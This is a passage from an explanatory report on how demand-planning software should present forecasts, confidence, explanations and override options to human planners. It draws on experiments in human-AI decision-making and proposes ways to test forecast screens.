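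One possible reason is that neither interval ended at the best level. When shortages cost twice as much as surpluses, the best level covers demand two-thirds of the time, but the top of a 50% interval covers it 75% of the time and the top of a 95% interval 97.5%. People therefore had to pick a point inside the range. Goodwin and colleagues propose a simple rule for doing so and find that applying it to 85% intervals would lead to nearly optimal decisions.

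Descriptions of good and bad outcomes can also make decisions worse. In the experiment in Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal's *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, people who received such scenarios along with past demand made production decisions further from the best ones.

It is probably better for the software to calculate the order and show the extra stock as its own line, such as "expected sales 1,400, plus 164 because running out costs four times as much as leftover stock". The separate line makes a planner less likely to add a second safety margin. To calculate the order, the software needs a *predictive distribution*, which gives the probability of every level of sales. The textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty* ranks this as the most sophisticated kind of forecast, above intervals and single numbers.

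### Confidence scores compared with drivers

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, made an early comparison between confidence scores and the kind of explanation that driver panels use. They asked 72 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. In each of 40 cases, participants made their own prediction, saw information about the AI and then chose between their prediction and the AI's. Half of them saw a confidence score, expressed as how many times out of ten the model is correct about similar people.

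Without the confidence score, people chose the model's prediction about equally often whether the model was sure or unsure. With the score, they chose the prediction more often when the model's confidence was above 80%. This was true even of participants who had to hand over the decision without seeing the prediction.

Another nine people saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of the score. Their choices didn't vary with the model's confidence, and they chose the AI's prediction significantly less often than people who saw the score. A chart in which no bar stands out could in theory show that the model is unsure, but these participants showed no sign of reading it that way. With groups of nine, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

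The confidence score helped people decide when to rely on the AI, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Participants got 65% of cases right on their own, compared with the AI's 75%, and they were less accurate than the AI even when its confidence was low. Using their own judgement when the score was low therefore had no advantage. When the score was high, they mostly agreed with the AI anyway.

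Some participants also knew the person's marital status, which the model lacked, and the researchers pointed this out to them. This made no significant difference, but the model was only about one percentage point less accurate without marital status, so knowing it was much less useful than knowing about a 300-case order.

### Scores that are too high or too low

The scores in that experiment were well calibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of poorly calibrated scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Their 126 participants judged which of three cities a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each of the three groups of 42 saw a different average confidence from the AI.

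| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

When the model's displayed confidence was ten percentage points too high or too low, people lost about 40% of the benefit of the AI. Those who saw inflated confidence followed more wrong advice, while those who saw understated confidence rejected more good advice. Only 26% of the first group and 29% of the second recognised that the confidence was wrong.

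In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and showed them after each practice photograph whether the answer was right. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the miscalibration, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less, even though these were as accurate as before. They rejected more good advice, and the extra information didn't significantly improve their results. A company that finds its confidence scores are too high should therefore correct the scores rather than warn planners about them.

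A different weakness of showing a model's past accuracy is that it can increase people's use of less accurate advice too. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared how people use advice from an algorithm, a human expert and a system that combines the two. People expected the combined system to be the most accurate, but they didn't use its advice more. When they saw accuracy figures, they used advice from all three sources more, and relied most on the more accurate ones.

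This should help a company that wants planners to choose between two models. It also applies to buyers who receive a forecast that a planner has overridden, since that forecast combines the planner's judgment with the algorithm's output. But a record such as "right 80% of the time" is the same for good and bad forecasts, so it can't help planners tell them apart.

### Intervals on a hospital planning screen

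Most of these participants weren't planners. In the preprint *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested intervals on people who do work similar to planning. Their prototype forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days. Twelve ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses at one hospital tried it with and without shaded bands showing 95% intervals.

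Participants were very good at finding the days on which they had to change the staffing plan. They scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards naming the right days and penalises naming wrong ones. When they had to find the days with the least certain or most certain forecasts, they scored between 0.28 and 0.50. Many looked for where the uncertainty band was highest or lowest instead of where it was widest or narrowest, and a note explaining how to read the band didn't solve the problem.

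The bands also reduced participants' confidence in their decisions, from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Confidence was not significantly related to how well people did the tasks, although lower confidence can be a sensible response to an uncertain forecast. Adding a chart of past forecasts and outcomes raised average confidence to 4.44, but the increase was not statistically significant, and everyone saw that version last, when they had the most practice.

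Even people who understood the bands asked what they were supposed to do with them. One ward manager's answer was to plan spare staff for days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend replacing the bands with simpler signals, such as a written warning above a certain level of uncertainty, and linking them to an action. They didn't test these alternatives, and 16 people from one hospital are too few for a firm conclusion. But a company shouldn't assume that experienced planners can read an interval just because they read forecasts every day.

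The prototype also suggested six changes to the shift plan, with or without a short reason. People accepted about 4.5 of them either way. Eye-tracking glasses showed that people spent a smaller share of their time looking at the shift plan when the reasons were on the screen.

### Leaving the sure cases to the model

A company can also use the model's confidence to decide which cases people see. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (updated August 2026), Agarwal and colleagues work out the best way to do this for a task with two possible answers. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not.

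The method depends on one curve, V(x), which is the share of correct answers people give when a calibrated AI tells them a statement has probability x of being true. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is lower than that, the company does better by letting the AI decide.

The researchers estimated the curve from 45,030 judgements by 1,501 people. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added useful information. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by copying the AI. They under-responded to confident predictions, mostly because of the overconfidence described earlier.

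The researchers then tested several policies on new participants.

| Policy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people the rest without its help | 74.7% |
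| AI decides the confident cases, people the rest with its help | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between the AI and people was better than leaving them all to either. Once the AI had taken the confident cases, showing people its probability for the others added only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing the cases without showing the probability also reduced the average time people spent per statement by more than 60%, counting the automated statements as taking no time.

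In the row with three probabilities, people did as well with a rough indication of confidence as with an exact one, which is useful to know when designing a screen. They still saw numbers, so the result doesn't show that red, yellow and green lights would work as well.

The division changes as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, with web access. It was right 86.4% of the time by itself. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. Letting people decide every case with the model's help would reduce accuracy to 83.0%. These predictions use the original curve and assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

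### Dividing up the forecasts

In planning, the equivalent policy would send forecasts with narrow intervals straight to ordering and leave the rest for planners to review. A planner with several hundred products would have more time for each one she reviewed, and she could no longer make small, needless changes to steady sellers. Whether the company would gain depends on conditions that are harder to meet in demand planning than in the fact-checking experiment.

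The intervals have to be calibrated within each product group. In the invented example above, the intervals for new products are much too narrow, so the software would automate too many of those forecasts. The intervals would also need recalibrating as the market changes, and a sudden change, such as a new competitor, can make past errors a poor guide to future ones.

The company also has to decide which forecasts count as "confident". A forecast can be slightly or badly wrong, and the same percentage error costs more on a product with large sales, so money is a better basis for the decision. Even with the best order, uncertainty about the soft drink costs €273 a week on average. If the model's distribution is right, that is the most a planner could save on average, even if she knew each week's sales in advance. For a product with the same costs and a standard deviation of 20 cases, the limit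 is €28 a week, which may not be worth her time.

Planners must also be able to improve on the forecasts they receive. The fact-checkers could look things up, whereas the people who predicted incomes had little to add when the AI was unsure. An interval can be wide because the model has too little data, as with a new product (*epistemic* uncertainty), or because sales depend on chance (*aleatoric* uncertainty). A planner who has spoken to suppliers may reduce epistemic uncertainty, as the car parts merchants seem to have done with new parts, but she can't predict next week's storm any better than the software can. If she were sent every forecast with a wide interval, she would spend some of her time on ones she can't improve.

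The most serious difficulty is that planners may have private information about forecasts the model is sure of. The supermarket chain could place its extra order even when the interval is narrow. If the software set the soft drink's stock automatically that week at 1,564 cases, the average cost would be about €680, compared with €273 if the order had been included in the forecast and 1,864 cases stocked. The fact-checking policy didn't need to handle this problem separately because the researchers measured how people performed at each level of AI confidence, including whatever they found out for themselves. A planning company would have to measure the same thing on its own products, and planners would need a way to report news about forecasts that the software hasn't sent them for review.

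## Designing the override step

In many planning tools, a planner overrides a forecast by typing a new number and pressing enter. A company can redesign this step by changing which forecasts the planner reviews, which figures she may edit and what she has to explain.

### Which forecasts to review

IESE reports that most managers at Zara were more likely to override the pricing tool's recommendations when they had too many to check. They may have fallen back on their old habit of cutting prices to clear stock. The finding comes from records of seven clearance sales, and the busiest managers may also have had the most difficult products. Still, it suggests that a shorter review list could improve decisions as well as save time.

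In the opinion article *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, Van Hove (2024), a software company employee, advises planners to override forecasts only for important products that are hard to forecast. In the spare-parts experiment, a fifth of the products accounted for 97% of the benefit from overrides, which supports the focus on important products.

Van Hove also describes a measure used at Kraft Heinz, the share of computer forecasts that planners leave unchanged. It usefully describes how much work the software saves, but it would be a risky target because a planner can raise the share by ignoring the supermarket chain's extra order.

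### When to show no recommendation

The software can also leave some decisions without a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 people, who each made 25 decisions. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had data only on personality type. All engineering applicants were good candidates, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants.

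| Recommendations shown | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best for all applicants, some withheld | 78.8% |
| Best for sales and communications applicants | 81.6% |
| Best for sales and communications applicants, some withheld | 80.1% |

People who received the algorithm's best recommendation for every applicant did about as well as the algorithm would have done alone. Withholding the recommendation for some personality types helped a little.

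Designing the recommendations for the sales and communications applicants helped more. The algorithm now advised against hiring one personality type, although at least half of all applicants of that type were good. Participants already knew to hire the engineers of that type, so they could ignore the advice for those engineers and use it for the applicants they were unsure about. Withholding some of these recommendations didn't help further.

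The most accurate recommendation is therefore not always the best one to give a person who has information the model lacks. Suppose the soft drink normally sells 1,400 cases a week, and the supermarket chain orders 300 extra in one week out of ten. A model trained on all the weeks would forecast the average, 1,430, which is 30 cases too high in ordinary weeks. In a week with an extra order, the planner adds 300 and gets 1,730, also 30 too high. If the company removes the extra orders from the sales history, both forecasts are correct. This only works if the planner reliably reports the orders. The participants in the hiring game had an advantage over her because they could see exactly how jobs, personality types and ability were related.

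McLaughlin and Spiess also give a rule for companies that have only records of decisions people made without advice. The rule is to recommend the opposite decision in the kinds of cases where people were usually wrong, and otherwise to recommend nothing. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, "usually" means at least half the time. The rule is safe as long as people accept the advice at least as readily when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right.

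A planning tool could show a warning only for the kinds of override that have usually made forecasts worse. Suppose that 70 of the last 100 small increases to steady sellers made the forecast worse and the other 30 improved it. A warning that stopped half of each group would have prevented 35 bad overrides and 15 good ones. Van Hove proposes a similar "nudge" that appears when a machine-learning model predicts that an override is unlikely to help.

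The company should count cases or euros here, not overrides. In the earlier table of drinks, one good override outweighed three bad ones, so a warning that stopped all four would have done harm.

### Asking for the planner's view first

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. For example, the software could ask the planner for her own forecast before it shows the model's number or the drivers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) includes cognitive forcing among the approaches that have shown promise against over-reliance, but still describes over-reliance as a persistent problem.

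The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on having people decide before seeing the model's output. Deciding first helped people correct the model's mistakes on New York apartments, but in the hiring experiment with a hidden personality rating, it didn't stop them from relying less on their own knowledge when they saw the AI's reasoning. In the bread experiment, participants entered their own order first and still rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations.

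Demand planners have particular reasons to avoid making a forecast separate from the model's. A planner who has entered 1,200 cases may average that with the model's 1,400, and averaging makes people lose part of their private information. Making a separate forecast for each of several hundred products would also take up much of her week.

A better opening question is probably "Do you know anything about this week that may be missing from our data?" It prompts her to recall the supermarket's order before she reads a plausible list of drivers, and it doesn't produce a second forecast. This is still only a suggestion, similar to one Chen and colleagues made after the hiring experiment.

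### Changing the total, an input or one effect

When the planner has something to change, the software can let her type a new total, correct an input and rerun the model, or enter the size of one effect.

For the cancelled promotion, correcting the input is the best of these options, because subtracting the promotion's bar leaves the forecast too high. But planners can also do damage by changing inputs, as Sroginis found at a large British household goods retailer (*The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, 2021).

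The retailer's planners could add events such as "Back to college" to the forecasting model, which then estimated how much each event affected sales. In principle this is easier than an override, because the planner only has to enter when the event happens, and one entry can cover thousands of products. But the planners overused this feature. At least one event applied to 92% of the 197,007 combinations of product and store, and some combinations had as many as 31. Almost half of these additions were for products with no more than three weeks of sales, which is too little data for any model to estimate an event's effect.

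The company hadn't saved its original forecasts, so Sroginis built a simple forecasting model for comparison. Adding the planners' events to the model didn't change its average error in the weeks with events. When Sroginis removed the events with no predictive value, the remaining ones improved accuracy. The planners therefore knew about some events that mattered, but mixed them with others that didn't.

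Planners also often changed the forecast again after adding an event. In those weeks, the company's error was more than four times that of the simple model. Some of that gap could come from the company's own software, but the pattern is consistent with double counting. By contrast, when planners adjusted a promotion forecast for one product in one store, the company's forecasts were more accurate than the simple model's. Nearly all of those adjustments were reductions.

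A planning tool could therefore let the planner correct facts, such as whether a promotion is still on, while the software could check whether it has enough history to estimate the effect of a new kind of event. If there isn't enough, the planner must enter the size of the effect as "+300", for example, instead of a new total, as in the private information adjustment from the earlier experiments. This also avoids a problem with Feddersen's adjustable tool, where editing a weekly pattern changed many days at once.

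### Sorting the news

Before entering an effect, the planner has to decide which news matters. In an experiment with 188 people, most of them recruited online, Sroginis tested whether organising the news would help. Participants forecast sales of supermarket products during a promotion and read short statements about it. Some statements reported facts about the campaign, such as a budget cut, which moved sales by about 10%. Others gave market research or enthusiastic comments from colleagues, which had no predictive value.

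Some participants saw all the statements in one block of text, while others had to click through three groups called "Promotions", "Marketing Research" and "Other". Sroginis also varied the forecasting model. One version left out promotions, so its forecasts had to be raised by about 50%. The other included them, and its forecasts needed no change on average.

| Model | Statements | Average change needed | Average change made | Effect on error |
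|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores promotions | One block | +50% | +31.9% | −31% |
| Ignores promotions | Three groups | +50% | +21.7% | −26% |
| Includes promotions | One block | 0% | +10.6% | +95% |
| Includes promotions | Three groups | 0% | +2.9% | +56% |

Grouping the statements made people less likely to mark worthless ones as useful. It also made their changes to the forecast smaller, whether or not it needed changing. With the model that ignored promotions, people were already adding too little, and grouping led them to add even less. Sroginis concludes that the grouped layout mostly restrained people. Average error did not differ statistically significantly between the two layouts, although results varied less from person to person when the statements were grouped.

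Participants in both versions still entered a single percentage. The experiment therefore tested ways of presenting news to planners, but not whether planners would do better by entering a separate figure for each effect.

### Warnings, limits and reasons

A tool can guide planners with advice or restrict what they may enter. Neither approach worked well in a 2011 study by Goodwin and colleagues, which Sroginis cites. People either made overly large changes or ignored the system's recommendations.

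A limit on the size of overrides also seems a poor fit for the evidence in company records. A 10% cap would block the overrides for the supermarket's order (21% of the forecast) and the cancelled promotion (25%), but allow the small changes that often make forecasts worse. A minimum size would fit the evidence better, but a planner who wants to add 3% could enter 10% to get around it. A dismissible warning on the kinds of override that have usually failed is probably safer than either rule.

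Many companies ask planners to give a reason for each override. Van Hove suggests recording a reason code with the product, the customer and any warning the planner saw, so that planners can later see which of their reasons tend to be right. The article includes no test of this suggestion. Sroginis writes that neither researchers nor companies yet know how to control planners' biases effectively.

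Requiring a reason slows every override, so it may discourage good ones along with bad ones. It can also become a formality if planners pick the first item on the list. Its effect depends largely on which reasons are accepted. In another experiment by Sroginis, students reacted more strongly to enthusiastic remarks such as "With this promotion we just can't go wrong" than to facts that did predict sales. Accepting "marketing expects a strong week" as a reason would record this mistake without preventing it. If the field asks for a source and a quantity, such as "order confirmed by the sales team, 300 cases", the company has something to check afterwards.

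### Feedback at Zara

After the sale, the company can show planners how their overrides turned out. At Zara, the weekly reports used to show stock levels, and managers tried to sell nearly everything as soon as possible. The pricing tool was designed to maximize revenue over the whole clearance sale, which could mean smaller discounts at the start, so managers who judged it by unsold stock had reason to think it was wrong. Managers who made more overrides earned less revenue.

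Zara later changed its dashboards to show managers the revenue they had achieved and help them interpret it. IESE reports that adherence rose strongly among the managers who had overridden the tool most. A company that copies this should keep some planners on the old dashboard for comparison, because people who override unusually often in one season may well override less in the next even without the change. More adherence helped Zara because the overrides were losing money, but it would not help everywhere.

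Feedback doesn't always have this effect. In the bread experiment, seeing the running profits made little difference to acceptance. Zara's managers had been following the wrong measure, so they had more to learn from a new one.

Feedback on a single week can mislead. In the earlier stock example, the smaller order was cheaper in most weeks but cost more on average. The screen should show the total over many weeks, in euros.

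### Effort and pay

A planner may accept a doubtful forecast because checking it isn't worth the trouble to her. Holstein and colleagues express this as a formula. A person who cares only about their own reward and effort accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(own) − λ / (γ + β).

P(AI) is the chance that the AI is right, and P(own) is the chance that the person would be right after working on the problem. λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one.

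Suppose a planner who investigated a forecast would get it right 80% of the time, while the model is right 70% of the time. Getting it right rather than wrong is worth €10 to her, and investigating takes effort she values at €2. Investigating is then worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points, so she accepts the forecast as long as the model is right at least 60% of the time. Here it would raise her chance by only 10 points, which is worth €1 on average, less than the effort. She over-relies on the model even though she knows exactly how good it is, and a better explanation wouldn't change that unless it made checking easier.

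In theory, a bonus of λ / P(own) for each correct answer reached independently removes the problem. Here the bonus would be €2.50. Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants could accept the AI's answer immediately or answer themselves.

| Pay for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer immediately | Correct | Chose to answer alone but gave the AI's answer |
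|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 17.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for answering alone | 13.0% | 63.2% | 45.4% |
| 3p, plus 6p for answering alone when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the AI's answers immediately. Many then gave its answer anyway, and some wrote that they did this to collect the money. The bonus for uncertain cases also led people to rely less on the AI where it was better than they were, and they got through fewer photographs.

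Holstein and colleagues report that this targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy and that the general one reduced it. But these differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group, chance alone would normally produce differences that small. The change in behaviour is much more certain than any change in accuracy.

Most planners receive a salary, so the amounts don't apply to them, but they could still game their incentives. A company that rewards independent judgement may get overrides of a few cases made only to show that someone reviewed the forecast. One that rewards acceptance may get no overrides even when a promotion has been cancelled. It seems safer to judge planners on the accuracy or cost of their final forecasts compared with the baseline, counting losses as well as gains so that needless changes carry a risk.

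### Editing or guiding a language model

Some companies now put a language model between the forecasting software and the planner. The planner can either edit each number the model recommends or give it general instructions and let it place the orders. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements in a classroom experiment with 69 participants.

The participants managed stock in a computer game based on real sales data from the fashion retailer H&M. They played up to three games, each with a different arrangement. In one, they saw the order calculated by conventional inventory software and entered the final order. In another, they also saw a language model's recommendation and its reasons before entering the order. In the third, the language model placed the orders, and the game paused every four periods so participants could type advice to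 the model.

| Who placed the orders | Profit score |
|---|---|
| Inventory software alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the software's order | 0.466 |
| Language model, using the software's order | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance | 0.464 |
| Person, after also seeing the language model's order and reasons | 0.534 |

Letting people edit the language model's recommendation worked clearly better than the other two arrangements involving people, and it also worked better than the model alone. Guidance brought no visible benefit over the model alone.

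The people who edited orders seem to have added knowledge about the situation. In one game, some deliveries never arrived, but the inventory software kept counting them as stock in transit and ordered too little. The language model sometimes failed to detect this, and participants raised the orders. In another game, participants ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached.

It isn't clear that guidance did worse because people had to type advice. People who edited could act in every period, while those who guided could act only in every fourth, so a lost delivery could do damage for several periods before the people guiding could respond. Baek and colleagues also note that better models or more frequent guidance could narrow or even reverse the gap. The participants were not professional planners, and three games are a small sample of the products a company sells.

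Participants in the inventory game improved on a recommendation that came with written reasons, whereas the reasoning in the earlier hiring experiment led people to use less of what they knew. The inventory participants saw new sales and deliveries in every period, so they had fresh evidence to compare with the text. No version of the game showed the recommendation without the reasons, so we can't tell whether the text helped.

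A separate test without people supports keeping the conventional software in the process. A company should hold more stock when running out becomes more expensive. As Baek and colleagues raised the ideal chance of meeting demand from 50% to 95%, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% when the software placed the orders, but only from 74% to 76% when a language model ordered by itself. A language model is therefore a poor choice for calculating safety stock, though it may be good at noticing that a delivery is missing.

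### An override screen for the soft drink

Suppose the model forecasts 1,400 cases for a week with a promotion and a holiday. The retailer has cancelled the promotion, but nobody has updated the calendar. The supermarket chain has also ordered 300 extra cases. The table describes a screen that would handle both the cancellation and the extra order, and marks which parts of the design are based on tests.

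| Part of the screen | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question before the forecast appears | The planner notes the supermarket's order | Inference |
| Complete list of inputs | Past sales, prices, promotions, public holidays | Tested: naming the inputs reduced prediction error by 25% |
| Date of each input, with old ones flagged | "Promotions: last updated 12 days ago" | Inference |
| Correction of an input, then a rerun | Without the promotion, the forecast falls to 1,050 | Inference |
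| Size of any effect the model lacks | The planner enters +300, which gives 1,350 | Tested with students and online workers |
| Reason and source for each change | "Retailer's email, Friday" and "Order confirmed by sales team" | Inference, proposed by Van Hove |
| Results over many weeks | Errors and costs with and without her changes | Partly tested: clearer revenue feedback raised adherence at Zara |

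The drivers appear next to the inputs, so a planner who sees "promotion +275" can tell that the old calendar is worth checking by phone. If she switches the promotion off, the rerun replaces the forecast, so she doesn't subtract the 275 herself. The software should warn her at this point that its data contain no holiday week without a promotion. It adds the safety stock afterwards, on a separate line.

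The tested parts come from separate experiments, so nobody knows whether their benefits add up, or whether a planner with several hundred products would put up with this many steps. In a week when every input is up to date and she has no news, she should be able to accept the forecast with one click.

The software also has to save all three forecasts (1,400, 1,050 and 1,350 cases), because the final number alone doesn't show what she contributed. If customers buy 1,320 cases, the baseline forecast missed by 80 and the final forecast by 30, so her changes together removed 50 cases of error. Scoring them one at a time would make the promotion correction look harmful even though it was right, because the forecast with only that correction was 270 cases too low. In the original forecast, the outdated promotion and the missing order had almost cancelled each other out.

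The feedback should therefore also check the facts the planner entered. If the promotion was off and the chain took 260 cases instead of the 300 she estimated, she learns that her information was right but her estimate was a little high, which she couldn't have learned from total sales.

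## Testing a driver panel before adopting it

Most of the evidence on driver panels comes from online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, so a company can't tell from it how its own planners will respond. The company can find out by running a trial that changes only what planners see on the screen. They keep the same model, products and deadlines, and the software randomly selects what appears next to each forecast.

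### Four screens and two benchmarks

| Screen | What the planner sees for the soft drink | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 1,400 cases | How planners do now |
| List of inputs | 1,400, "uses past sales, prices, promotions and public holidays" | Whether it helps to know what the model includes |
| Drivers | 1,400, "promotion +275, holiday +125" | Whether amounts help more than a list |
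| Drivers and confidence | The same, plus "80% interval: 1,150 to 1,650" | Whether showing uncertainty adds anything |

The drivers screen leaves out the list so that the company can compare the two. A company that plans to show both should add the list to the last two screens, but it will then learn only what drivers add to a list. Everything else, including warnings and the option to rerun the model, should be the same on all four screens.

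The company also needs to know how accurately the model and the planners each forecast on their own. The software saves every baseline forecast, so the model's accuracy is easy to calculate. To measure the planners' accuracy, the company has to have them forecast some products without seeing the model's number. These products should be a separate random sample, because a planner who has just written down her own forecast may average it with the model's.

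### Beating both the model and the planner

Complementary performance means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone, which is a much harder standard than doing better than the person alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the results also covered the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

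The analysis also found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave an explanation. This comparison is exploratory and doesn't show that people working with the AI did better than the AI alone, though a vendor could quote it in favour of driver panels. AI agents selected the papers, excluding simple predictive models, and extracted the data, with only small human checks.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sets out formal conditions for complementary performance in yes-or-no judgements. In one of its seven medical case studies, radiologists diagnosed knee scans, saw a simulated AI's answer and then decided again. The table covers the 507 cases in which either the radiologist's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

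| Radiologist's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 |

*Human correction* holds if the person is right more often than wrong when the final answer sides with them against the AI. It fails here, because the person was right in 202 of these cases and wrong in 238. *Algorithmic correction* holds if the AI is right more often than wrong when the final answer sides with it against the person. It holds here, because the AI was right in 46 of these cases and wrong in 21. If people never change an answer they share with the AI, the pair is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone exactly when both conditions hold.

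Over all 1,548 cases, the radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI alone 80%, and the radiologists and AI as a pair 77%. Compared with the AI alone, the pair gained 202 right answers and lost 238. Compared with the radiologists alone, it gained 46 and lost 21. The radiologists sometimes changed answers they shared with the AI, which gained one more right answer and lost 11. To allow for this, the general version of the theorem requires each gain to exceed the net loss from such changes.

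In three of the seven studies, clinicians working with the AI did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and their corrections did not improve on it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest a different problem, because the clinicians in these four studies lost far more by keeping their own mistakes than by accepting the AI's. In one study, radiologists kept their right answer when the AI was wrong in 202 of 223 cases (91%), but adopted the AI's right answer when they were wrong in only 46 of 284 (16%). In the other three, the figures were about 85% and between 34% and 41%.

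Forecasts can't be sorted neatly into right and wrong. If customers buy 1,400 cases when the model forecast 1,300 and the planner 1,500, both forecasts were wrong, but their average is exactly right. A company should therefore test for complementary performance by comparing average costs, and use counts of right and wrong forecasts to find out why the planners fell short.

### What to record

The main outcomes are the error and the cost after the override, for every forecast in the trial, including those the planner left alone.

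The company should also record separately how often planners accept good forecasts and how often they accept bad ones. It has to define "bad" beforehand, so that nobody can later choose a definition that makes the panel look better. For example, a bad forecast could be one that would have led to an order costing at least €100 more than the best order.

To measure how much planners use private information, the company needs examples where it knows what the planner knew. If a planner has heard of an extra order for 300 cases and adds 210, she has used 70% of that information. Her changes in weeks when she has no news show how much she adjusts for no good reason.

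The time a panel takes also matters. If it adds 30 seconds for each of 300 products every week, a planner spends an extra two and a half hours a week.

Surveying planners about their trust in a new screen or counting how many forecasts they accept, as companies often do, is not enough to judge it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. They point out that someone can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, and someone who distrusts it may still have to use it. Agreement rates and switching rates, each reported in eight of the studies, measure how often people follow the AI or change their minds, but not whether they should have.

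More useful measures look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who were initially wrong switch to the AI's correct answer, and *relative self-reliance* is how often people who were initially right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. For the radiologists, these were the 16% and 91%. Calculating either measure requires the person's first answer, which is why 20 of the 22 studies had people decide before seeing the AI's advice.

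Raees and Papangelis list feature-based explanations, a category that includes driver panels, among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance. They also list showing the AI's uncertainty. But they cite only two studies for the finding on explanations and one for the finding on uncertainty. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI, so even a small trial with real planners would add to the evidence.

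### Planting errors in a sandbox

A company can test which forecast errors a driver panel helps planners catch by planting known kinds of errors in a sandbox, a copy of the planning tool that can't place orders. Live forecasts contain too few such errors for this test. If the company builds the cases from past weeks, it can usually tell from actual sales what the right forecast would have been.

| Case | What the company does | Right response |
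|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Adds a false promotion to a week that had none, and gives the planner an email cancelling it | Switch the promotion off |
| Missing input | Picks a week with an extra order, hides the order from the model and shows the planner the confirmation | Add the order |
| Wrongly learned relationship | Weakens the promotion effect in a copy of the model, and provides the results of earlier promotions | Raise the forecast |
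| Wrong drivers, good forecast | Shuffles the amounts in the driver panel | Leave the forecast alone |
| No error | Gives the planner news that the model already includes | Leave the forecast alone |

After the first three changes, the software has to recalculate the drivers. Otherwise the panel would describe the original model, and the trial would test an unfaithful panel by accident.

The shuffled drivers also work as a placebo. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, compared with 7 for highlighting random words. The AI was better than people at this task, so following it more often would have helped. If planners do nearly as well with shuffled drivers as with real ones, they aren't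 learning much from the amounts.

Before the sandbox test, the company should tell planners that some forecasts contain errors, but not which ones. It should disguise the products, because planners may remember how the real ones sold. The share of bad forecasts should be close to the share in real work, since planners who keep finding errors will start to suspect every number. Afterwards, the company has to explain every planted error, or a planner may carry a false belief about a promotion back to her real work. Managers shouldn't use the results in appraisals.

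A short pilot would show whether planners understand the task, which was the problem with the planted error that Feddersen dropped.

### Blocking overrides in live use

Planners may do well in a sandbox and still ignore the panel when they are busy, so the company also has to test the screens in live planning. For most demand forecasts, it can compare both the baseline forecast and the override with what customers bought. Where the override changes the outcome, as with prices or products that sell out, the company has to block a random share of overrides, as Zalando did.

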